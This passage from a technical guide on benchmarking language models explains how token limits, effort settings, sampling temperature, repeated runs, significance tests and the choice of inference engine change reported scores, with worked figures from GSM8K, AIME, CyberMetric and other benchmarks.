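Where the sweeps overlap, their scores differ by at most one question.

At a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses finished, but accuracy was 51.55%. At least 10.75 points of that accuracy, or about 142 questions, must therefore have come from responses that hit the limit. Most of these had presumably stated the answer already and were still checking it or writing it up, though the extractor may sometimes have picked up a matching number from the working.

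The truncation rate is closer to the maximum gain from a higher token limit than to the share of questions lost to the current one. With greedy decoding, finished responses should stay the same, so a higher limit should change only the truncated ones. At 512 tokens, the maximum was 3.0 points, and doubling the limit added 1.14. At 1,024 tokens, the maximum was 0.2 points, which is two or three questions.

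Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 therefore changed almost nothing. Seven final answers differed, of which one went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right. Fewer than seven responses hit the lower limit in the first sweep, so ordinary variation between runs probably caused some of the changes.

The higher limit also increased mean response length by only 2.9 tokens, or 1%, because nearly all the responses ended on their own long before 4,096. This adds about 3,800 tokens over the whole test, and a single response that continued from 1,024 to 4,096 would account for 3,072 of them.

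### A five-token limit in SecEval

Very short token limits suit tasks where the answer is a word or a letter. In SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the answer is the letters of the correct options, and the limit of five tokens is enough for "ABCD". But the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed.

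The evaluation code saved the error messages as responses. The extractor then searched them for letters from A to D, and a few of the letters it found happened to match the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% without answering any questions. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

The five-token limit may also have lowered the scores of models whose requests went through. On a question where the correct answers were A and D, Gemma-4 wrote only "D: Ensuring backend services". This response breaks off mid-phrase after roughly five tokens, which left no room for a second letter. Berriche and colleagues attribute single-letter answers like this to a conflict between the instructions and the wording of the questions, and that conflict may well be part of the cause.

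### When reasoning uses up the limit

A model that writes out its reasoning first can reach the token limit before it starts its answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* includes a separate run of Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. Every response hit the limit, and on average the reasoning took up all 256 tokens, yet accuracy was 8.4%. The extractor must have found those correct answers in the unfinished reasoning. A harness that deleted the reasoning before extracting answers would probably have reported 0%.

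With thinking off, the model scored 51.55% under the same limit, but it could use all 256 tokens for the answer. With thinking on, the reasoning and the answer had to share them, so the difference in scores doesn't mean that thinking made the model worse at arithmetic. Evaluators should record the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, or at least count the responses in which the reasoning never ended.

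*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from AIME, a competition maths exam, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The problem asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation, and the correct answer is 117. An 8-billion-parameter model found the right factorisation within a few hundred tokens, then kept repeating the same steps. It wrote "51 + 67 - 1 = 117" but ran out of tokens while restating the result, so its output ended at "answer is 11". The extractor found no final answer, and a rule that took the last number would have wrongly returned 11.

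A model can score lower when its reasoning is cut short than when it answers without reasoning. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model scored 17% on AIME problems with its reasoning cut short and 67% without reasoning.

### How much room hard questions need

A limit of 1,024 tokens was plenty for GSM8K but would be far too low for AIME. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* tested six reasoning models on AIME and three other maths benchmarks with a limit of 256K tokens, which was effectively no limit. It then calculated what each model would have scored with lower limits by counting every response over the limit as wrong. The table shows overall accuracy for three of the models.

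| Token limit | Qwen-3.6-Plus | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 7.8% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| 8K | 38.5% | 73.8% | 60.2% |
| 16K | 55.9% | 90.4% | 77.3% |
| 32K | 80.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| 256K | 92.2% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Mean tokens used at 256K | 18,099 | 4,844 | 8,619 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus scored highest of the six models with a 256K token limit, but it was 35 points behind Gemini-3-Flash at 8K. Step-Flash, which isn't in the table, had the lowest score at 256K (87.3%) and the highest at 2K (40.9%), because it writes fairly short solutions to easier problems and more of them fit within the 2K limit.

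Because all the scores come from the same responses, random variation between runs can't explain the differences. But the method gives no credit to a response that runs past the limit, even if it had already stated the right answer. Such responses can be common, as in the 256-token GSM8K run, so a real run with a tolerant extractor might score somewhat higher.

A limit of 32,768 tokens can still cut off some responses. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used that limit for eight models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fewer than 1% of any model's responses reached it. On AIME, the four reasoning models had truncation rates of 6.8% to 11.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the highest of the four listed rates was 2.3%. An average over several benchmarks could hide the truncation on AIME.

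Raising the limit further may not help, because some responses would never finish. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled the limit from 32K to 64K for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that truncation rates barely changed. Most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second.

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, saw something similar at much higher limits. They ran Qwen3.8-27B five times on each of 100 hard programming problems. Raising the token limit from 128,000 to 250,000 reduced the number of responses that hit it from 150 to 124 out of 500, and the score rose from 66.8% to 70.0%. Many of the unfinished responses already contained a complete solution that the model was still re-checking. In eight others, the model became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code, in one case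 repeating the same phrase 7,743 times.

Truncation can also make a model seem to have learned more from training than it did. In *Autodata* (2026), a paper on generating training data, Qwen3.5-4B hit a limit of 65,536 tokens on 17.06% of the questions in one benchmark. After one form of training, it hit the limit on only 1.85%. Some of the improvement in its score could therefore come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better.

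### Effort settings

Many reasoning models now have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that changes how much the model reasons. A lower effort level should make the model finish sooner, whereas a token limit cuts off the response whether or not the model has finished. Two models set to "high" may differ greatly in how much they reason.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at several effort levels with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy for six of them on the 30 AIME 2026 problems, averaged over ten attempts per problem.

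| Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 97.3% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 24 points at low effort and trails it by 2 at the highest level. With only 30 problems, the 2-point gap could be chance, but the 24-point gap is too large for that. The effect of effort level also depends on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, raising effort from low to the highest level tested added 11.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.6-sol.

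Effort levels mean different things in different models because developers built them differently. Sun and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the system message, while Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the reasoning. Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for exceeding a per-problem token budget. Sun and colleagues left out the proprietary models' "max" level because of its price, so their "highest" level is not always the highest a model offers.

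More effort sometimes brings little or no gain. GPT-5.5 gained 1.3 points on HLE, a very hard exam, when its reasoning effort setting went from high to xhigh, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measured how often models' verdicts on proofs agreed with the reference marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 84% of the time whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or about 10,400, but GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at xhigh.

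Higher effort can also push responses over the token limit. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) planned to run its questioning models at high effort, but Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 reasoning tokens in a single call and reached its 64,000-token maximum before completing the answer. At medium effort, it did better than the other two models did at high effort.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of binary addition problems at medium effort, depending on the input format. This happened most often on problems of intermediate size, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems got longer. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have concluded that GPT-5 found medium-sized sums especially hard. Excluding the unfinished responses would have raised accuracy at some of these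 sizes by up to 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Is a limit part of the test?

One reason to treat a token limit as part of the test is that long responses take time. In *JustFit* (2026), a model running on a MacBook got 29 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems right. On the one it missed, it hit the limit of 98,304 tokens. At the run's average speed of about 15 tokens per second, that response would have taken nearly two hours. For most purposes, an answer that takes that long is no better than a wrong one. Some limit is also needed to stop a model that repeats itself indefinitely.

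A reasoning model can use more tokens than a plain model and still score lower, and a token limit can lower its score further. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning on basic maths. Phi-4 scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per response, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with about 6,066. A limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score to 53.48%.

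Most benchmarks, however, are meant to measure knowledge or reasoning, and their token limits are often defaults that nobody chose with reasoning models in mind. The model that wrote "answer is 11" had solved the problem but scored zero because it used too many tokens, which matters only if the evaluator set out to measure token use.

A hard token limit is a poor measure of how concise a model could be. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that Qwen-4B averaged 62.4% with a limit of 8K tokens and 31.9% with a limit of 2,048. Two versions trained to write less scored 61.0% and 62.3% while averaging about 2,000 tokens per response. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained versions could still exceed 2,048 tokens on individual problems, but it suggests that much of the original model's output was unnecessary.

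Equal token limits don't give models equal budgets either. At the prices listed by Gao and colleagues, 128,000 output tokens would cost about $0.33 from Qwen3.8-27B and $1.54 from GPT-5.6-Terra. But Qwen wrote so many more tokens that one pass through the 100 programming problems cost $18.95, compared with $3.41 for Terra. An evaluator who wants to equalise cost or waiting time has to measure it directly.

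*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* argues against matched token budgets because they force models into settings their developers didn't intend. It instead treats the number of tokens as a result to report. This is reasonable for finding the best each model can do, but less useful to someone with a fixed amount to spend, who might get better results from a cheaper model at high effort than from an expensive one at low effort.

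A token limit is a legitimate part of the test if it represents a real constraint, such as a maximum cost or response time, and the evaluator sets it before seeing the scores. For a test of knowledge or reasoning, the limit should be high enough to have little effect on the score. If the evaluator wants to measure both ability and performance under a constraint, reporting accuracy at several limits is better than reporting it at one.

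### Choosing a limit

*DiffAdapt* (2025) sets a separate token limit for each model and benchmark. It runs the model with a generous limit such as 32K, finds the longest response and rounds its length to a nearby number. For Qwen3-4B, this gave 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. The method is simple, but it relies on a single extreme response, and if a 32K trial cuts responses off, their full length remains unknown.

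*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends raising the limit on a set of practice questions until truncation is near zero and accuracy has levelled off. This can be combined with the re-scoring method from the maths study, so that each model needs only one trial run:

1. Find the provider's minimum and maximum limits and the model's context window. Send a few requests, and make sure the harness records errors separately from responses.
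2. Run a few hundred practice questions from each benchmark at the highest affordable limit, with the effort level and prompt planned for the real test. Save each response's length and the reason it ended.
3. Calculate the truncation rate and accuracy at lower limits by counting every longer response as wrong.
4. For each benchmark, choose the lowest limit at which every model's accuracy is within a tolerance fixed in advance, such as half a point, of its accuracy in the trial. Use that limit for all the models.
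5. Read the responses that hit even the highest limit. If the model was making progress, try a higher one. If it was repeating itself, more tokens are unlikely to help, and the response should count as wrong.
6. Check the truncation rate again in the full run.

A small set of practice questions can miss long responses if they are rare. If none of 300 responses hits the limit, the true truncation rate is probably below 1%, but the same result from 30 responses would only show that the rate is probably below 10%.

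It is usually safer to set the limit too high than too low, because a higher limit uses no extra compute when responses end on their own. The exception is a model that often gets stuck, because every stuck response runs to the full limit. The published result should include the limit, the effort level, the truncation rate for each model and benchmark, and the median and 95th-percentile response lengths. Changing the model, prompt or thinking mode can make responses much longer, so a new trial run is needed after any such change.

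## Temperature, sampling and repeated runs

Sampling settings control how the inference engine chooses each token in a response. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, changing them raised one model's score from 17.2% to 57.2% on the same 500 questions. Sampling also makes scores vary from run to run, so evaluators need statistics to separate real differences from chance.

### From scores to a chosen token

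The model's raw output is a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The engine turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. For token i with score zᵢ, at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all tokens. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scores and gives the top token more of the probability, while raising it evens the probabilities out. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so engines use greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0.

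Suppose a model has worked through the typing-speed question and is about to write the answer, 52. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that it has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, repetition penalty 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| 51 | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 26.9% | 30.2% |
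| about | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0% | 11.1% |

Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities. Here "52" and "51" have a combined probability of 91%, so a top-p of 0.9 removes "about". Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and a top-k of 2 would have the same effect. Engines usually apply the temperature first. At T = 2, the top two tokens have a combined probability of only 81%, so a top-p of 0.9 would keep all three.

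A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that is already in the text, usually including the prompt. It divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it. The question mentions a speed of 52 words per minute, so the penalty lowers the score of the correct answer, "52". If the score for "51" had been 1.8, a penalty of 1.2 would have put "52" below it, and even greedy decoding would have picked the wrong number.

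These settings matter only for generative scoring. Probability scoring chooses no tokens, so it has nothing to sample.

### Which setting takes effect

A sampling setting can come from several places. From highest priority to lowest, they are:

1. the provider's own rules, if the model runs behind a company's interface
2. the command line
3. the task file
4. the generation configuration that the developer ships with the model
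5. the engine's default, which is greedy decoding in Transformers and a temperature of 1 in vLLM

If neither the user nor the task sets a temperature, lm-eval defaults to greedy decoding. The last two sources therefore matter mostly for scripts that call an engine directly, and for settings that people forget, such as a repetition penalty in the model's configuration. In Transformers, temperature has no effect while `do_sample` is false, so a user who wants sampling has to change both.

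Some providers don't let evaluators control temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) specifies greedy decoding throughout, but 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offer no control over temperature. Of these, 27 are OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, which reject the parameter. Five recent Anthropic models either reject it or silently ignore it, and one Google model also ignores it. A rejected request is easy to notice, but when a provider ignores the setting, the evaluator's log still lists a temperature of 0 even though each response is a random draw under settings the evaluator can't see.

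### Greedy and sampled runs of CyberMetric

The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. Its released script sets none of these and in effect decodes greedily. Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models with both the paper's settings and greedy decoding.

| Model | Change in points | Greedy | As the paper specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Merged | +40.0 | 17.2% | 57.2% |
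| Primus-Nemotron | +11.4 | 19.2% | 30.6% |
| Foundation-Sec | +1.8 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4 | +0.8 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | −1.2 | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.3 | −2.0 | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-OSS | −3.0 | 86.4% | 83.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | −3.0 | 89.8% | 86.8% |

Primus-Merged's marks changed on 274 of the 500 questions. Its net gain was 200 questions, so 237 must have changed from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong.

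Primus-Merged scored higher at the higher temperature because the extractor could find more of its answers, not because its cybersecurity knowledge improved. Under greedy decoding, the model often continued writing the prompt's instruction to answer in the form "ANSWER: X". In one response, it added that X was the letter of the correct answer and that no space should follow the colon, and the extractor found no answer. With sampling, the model answered the same question with "ANSWER: A" before drifting into other text, and the response was marked correct.

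A small difference in probability could produce such a large effect. For example, if continuing the instruction has a 55% probability and answering has 40%, the model continues the instruction every time under greedy decoding but answers 40% of the time under plain sampling.

The other models fit this explanation. The top four in the table are the ones that had trouble with the placeholder, and all four scored higher with sampling. Five of the other six scored slightly lower. GPT-5.4's family normally rejects the temperature setting, so its two runs may not have differed at all. Sampling seems to have helped only where the greedy response was broken, and fixing the prompt is a better remedy for that.

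### Temperature in controlled tests

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for nine reasoning models on three maths benchmarks. Even after averaging over seeds, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but a wider spread between seeds. Changing top-p in a similar sweep moved scores by up to 8 points, and higher values generally raised scores without widening the spread.

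Phi-4, a non-reasoning model, gave the opposite result in *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether nested expressions stay intact when written out and read back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature. Accuracy fell most on the most deeply nested expressions, from 34.6% to 12.7%, and stayed between 53% and 63% on shallow ones.

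One possible explanation for the difference, which neither study tests, is that a reasoning model can correct an unlucky token later, while a single wrong symbol in a long expression makes the answer wrong. Longer expressions also give more chances to sample a wrong symbol.

No single temperature is therefore fair to every model. *A Sober Look* recommends tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. As with chat templates, the tuning should use separate practice questions. Using the developer's recommended settings takes less work and is usually reasonable. Published results follow no common practice. Among the 20 models whose AIME 2024 settings *A Sober Look* lists, temperatures range from 0 to 0.7 and the number of runs from 1 to 64.

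Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make scores stable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran several reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano and found about as much variation between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which measured whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests, found much more stability at temperature 0. A single run matched the verdict from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single run is one of the five, but agreement is still clearly higher at temperature 0.

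### Why greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model

A passage that has already appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time, because language models are good at continuing patterns. Under greedy decoding, the model keeps repeating the passage if repetition is the most probable choice at every step. Sampling gives it some chance of stopping. If the model has a 90% chance of repeating itself at each of 20 points where it could do something else, it has an 88% chance of breaking the repetition at least once.

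Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that open reasoning models often loop at low temperatures. Larger models looped less. Distilled models, which developers train on another model's outputs, looped a lot even when the original model rarely did, so Pipis and colleagues think imperfect learning is a key cause. They showed two ways this can happen in an artificial graph path-finding task. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn, the model may give more probability to an easier step that leads back to where it was. Even when no step is hard to learn, a model tends to make similar errors from one step to the next, so it keeps choosing the same few steps.

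Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the responses were still much longer than necessary, so Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. *DTS* (2025), a paper on a decoding method that favours short, finished solutions, reports that models rarely escape an established loop, so raising the temperature may also come too late. Models stuck in a loop use up the token limit and give no answer. Anyone who tests a reasoning model with greedy decoding should therefore check the truncation rate before concluding that the model is bad at maths.

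### How much of a score is chance

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% on the 30 problems of an AIME test, this is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is 3.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the AIME score could easily be 18 points too high or too low, and the GPQA score 7 points. (lm-eval divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives slightly larger values.)

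This error combines the luck of which questions are in the test with the luck of the sampling. Averaging k runs reduces only the sampling part. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of getting question i right. The standard error of the average is then:

√((variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k) / n)

Suppose a model always solves 10 of 30 problems, never solves another 10 and solves the rest half the time. The standard error of its score is 9.1 points with one run, 7.7 with eight and 7.5 with 64, and it would stay at about 7.5 however many more runs were added. Eight runs produce 240 responses. Using one response for each of 240 different problems of the same kind would reduce the error to 3.2 points.

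Papers often report only the standard deviation between seeds, which leaves out how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. That is enough for a claim about a model's performance on a particular set of 30 problems, but not for a claim about its mathematical ability.

Repeated runs are still worth doing on small tests, and *A Sober Look* recommends at least ten. The developers of the model family that includes Open-RS1 had reported gains of 10–15% over their starting model. In the paper's re-test on AIME 2024, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% over ten runs, against 28.7% for the starting model.

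Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, usually runs small tests more times than large ones, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It runs a 40-question science test five times and a 66-task coding test three times, but runs tests with 1,000 or 3,000 questions only once. An exception is a set of 91 long office tasks, which it runs once, perhaps because of the cost.

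### Average-of-k and pass@k

Average-of-k, or avg@k, is the mean score over k responses to each question and estimates how often a single response is right. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of k responses is right. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected avg@8 is 10%, but its expected pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program's test suite. A chatbot user gets one answer per question, so avg@k is the better guide to their experience.

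The gap between pass@1 and pass@8 can be very large. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) tested EngGPT2, a model from the Italian company Engineering. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the model scored 45.2% on pass@1 and 92.1% on pass@8.

Even "pass@1" can refer to different calculations. That HumanEval score has a standard error of 2.0 points, which suggests that it averages all eight responses to each problem, because using one response to each of the 164 problems would give a standard error of about 3.9 points. In the same report's AIME results, pass@1 appears to use only the first response.

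### Eight repeats at temperature zero

Sassella and colleagues published lm-eval task files for AIME that set `do_sample: false`, `temperature: 0.0` and `repeats: 8`. If greedy decoding were repeatable, the harness would collect eight identical responses to each problem, and all the metrics would be equal. The table shows results for four of the models on AIME 2024.

| Model | Run through | First response | avg@8 | pass@8 |
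|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Transformers | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| EngGPT2 | vLLM | 53.3% | 42.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | vLLM | 70.0% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Azure | 73.3% | 75.0% | 86.7% |

Ministral's results are consistent with eight copies of the same response. Its eight-repeat run took almost 31 hours, compared with 4 hours for a single pass, and seems to have added no information.

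The vLLM models' outputs varied, most likely because tiny numerical differences changed which token had the highest probability. GPT-5 nano's responses were probably sampled randomly, since OpenAI's GPT-5 models don't accept a temperature setting.

Repeats like these can show whether a greedy score is reproducible on a given machine. EngGPT2's score was not reproducible. In a separate run with the same generation settings but one response per problem, the model scored 40.0%, solving four fewer problems than it did with the first of the eight responses. The average of 42.5% is a better estimate for that machine and software than either single score.

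These runs can't show how the model would do with normal sampling, because the variation between them comes from accidental numerical differences and nobody chose its size. Sassella and colleagues conclude from the rise to 73.3% that EngGPT2 can often find the right solution when it has several attempts. That is fair, since at least one attempt succeeded on 22 of the 30 problems. But Ministral effectively had only one attempt, so comparing its pass@8 with EngGPT2's is unfair.

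*A Sober Look* also lists the s1.1 models as tested in lm-eval with 64 runs at temperature 0. An evaluator who wants a meaningful avg@k or pass@k should turn sampling on and report the temperature.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Sassella and colleagues compared models using Welch's test, which treats two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. When both models answer the same questions, a paired test is usually more sensitive. McNemar's test, a paired test from 1947, compares the number of questions that only the first model got right (b) with the number that only the second got right (c), and leaves out the rest. If the models are equally accurate, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to be in either group.

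Suppose one model gets 119 of 198 questions right and another gets 108, a difference of 5.6 points. The unpaired standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so an unpaired comparison can't separate the difference from noise. A paired comparison uses only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. If there are 15 of these, the first model got 13 right and the second got 2. If each were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least that favourable to the first would occur only 0.4% of the time. If there are 61, the split is 36 to 25, and the probability is about 10%. The evaluator needs the mark for every question to tell these cases apart.

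*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to check whether a faster or compressed version of a model has lost accuracy, and provides a script that runs it on lm-eval's results. The adapted test is one-sided because it checks only for losses. If the true accuracies are equal, the variance of the measured difference is the share of questions on which the marks differ, divided by n. When accuracy is near 50% and the marks differ on 10% of questions, the unpaired formula makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

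In one experiment, a lower-precision version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 points below the original over more than 25,000 questions. According to a paired test, a loss that large had about a 1 in 59,000 probability of occurring by chance. Re-running the original changed the marks on 1.31% of questions, but the changes almost cancelled out, and the test correctly found no loss.

McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong mark per question from each model. Eight sampled responses to each of 30 problems are not 240 independent questions, so an evaluator with repeated runs should first average the marks for each problem. Kübler and colleagues provide a permutation test that can handle these averages, which may fall between 0 and 1.

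A test that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that two models are equal, as Singh points out. The test may just have had too few questions. To show equivalence, the evaluator has to declare a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and test whether the true difference lies within it. For an 80% chance of success when two models really are equally accurate, Singh calculates the number of questions as:

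n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions on which the marks differ, and m is the margin. With typical values of d for compressed models and their originals, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA, the latter nearly four times the number in GPQA Diamond. A 1-point margin requires four times as many questions as a 2-point margin.

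## Engines, hardware and computing resources

The inference engine can change a model's answers even when the weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) found that one model's GSM8K score ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the engine. Most of that gap came from settings that some engines apply by default. Rounding in the model's arithmetic also changes the text, but it usually affects scores much less. In agent tests, scores also depend on the computer's memory and the choice of scaffold.

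### How rounding can change an answer

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 12.3, 0.04 and 0.04. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 12.34 to 12.3 at each step and ends with 12.3. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and then 12.38 rounds to 12.4.

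Suppose that total is the score for the token "52", and another token scores 12.3. In one order of addition the two tokens tie, and in the other "52" is ahead. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, but it can still pick a different token in each case. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the response may differ too. Longer responses are more likely to change. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing, a 300-token response would change 26% of the time and a 10,000-token response almost always.

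The same engine on the same machine can give different text on different days, which rounding alone doesn't explain. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He attributes the variation to changes in the batch, the group of requests that the engine processes together. The GPU programs that carry out each operation, known as kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all the GPU's cores busy. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the output can change for reasons the user can't see. He argues against the common theory that the variation comes from cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, pointing out that a GPU gives exactly the same result each time it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data.

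Several other settings change the order or precision of the sums. With prefix caching, the engine saves its work on a shared opening, such as a set of few-shot examples, and reuses it, so it processes the prompt in pieces. Engines also offer several kernels for attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. llama.cpp and Ollama, another program for running models locally, keep more digits in some intermediate sums than the 16-bit format requires. The number of GPUs that share a model can also change a greedy response, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

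### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Transformers as the reference. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Every run used greedy decoding, 16-bit precision and the same type of GPU. The batch size was always one, which rules out the batching effect. They applied the chat templates themselves before passing the prompts to the engines, and averaged each result over twelve random seeds.

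The table shows the difference in points between the highest- and lowest-scoring engines, counting Transformers as one of them.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
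| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Ollama gave the lowest score in both cases with a double-digit gap. The 16.6-point gap was about the same at a temperature of 0.7 and grew to 17.2 points on a different type of GPU.

### An extra token and a repetition penalty

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of its low GSM8K scores. Ollama put a start token before the prompt even when Pape and colleagues used its raw-text option. The templates for the Llama and DeepSeek models already supply this token, so the models probably received it twice. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes a model less likely to reuse numbers from the question in its working. The researchers removed each default separately.

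| Model | Ollama's defaults | No added start token | No repetition penalty | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.9% | 69.2% | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 84.2% |

The start token lowered Llama's score by 8.34 points, and the penalty lowered DeepSeek's by 11.67. DeepSeek's separate gains add up to 19 points, which is more than its gap to Transformers, so the two effects overlap. The start token didn't lower Qwen3 4B's score because that model's template doesn't use one.

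LMDeploy also added a start token for the DeepSeek model. Removing the token raised LMDeploy's score from 73.5% to 78.2%. Every engine except Ollama was then within a quarter of a percentage point of Transformers, or three questions out of 1,319. The largest gap in the study therefore came mostly from configuration. An evaluator can avoid it by explicitly setting the repetition penalty to 1.0 and checking the token list that the engine received.

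### The differences that remain

Engines can still behave differently after their defaults are matched. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, while doing the same in llama.cpp lowered it by one question. When two tokens have exactly the same score, Transformers picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, but LMDeploy picks arbitrarily. After Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to follow the same rule as Transformers, the DeepSeek model lost seven GPQA questions and Llama's score stayed the same. None of the numerical optimisations they tested consistently raised or lowered scores, as one would expect if rounding is about as likely to make a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong.

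Running more seeds won't average out the effect of an engine's rounding. Most of the results had a standard deviation of zero across the twelve seeds because the engine produced the same score every time, and that score still included the effect of rounding on those particular questions.

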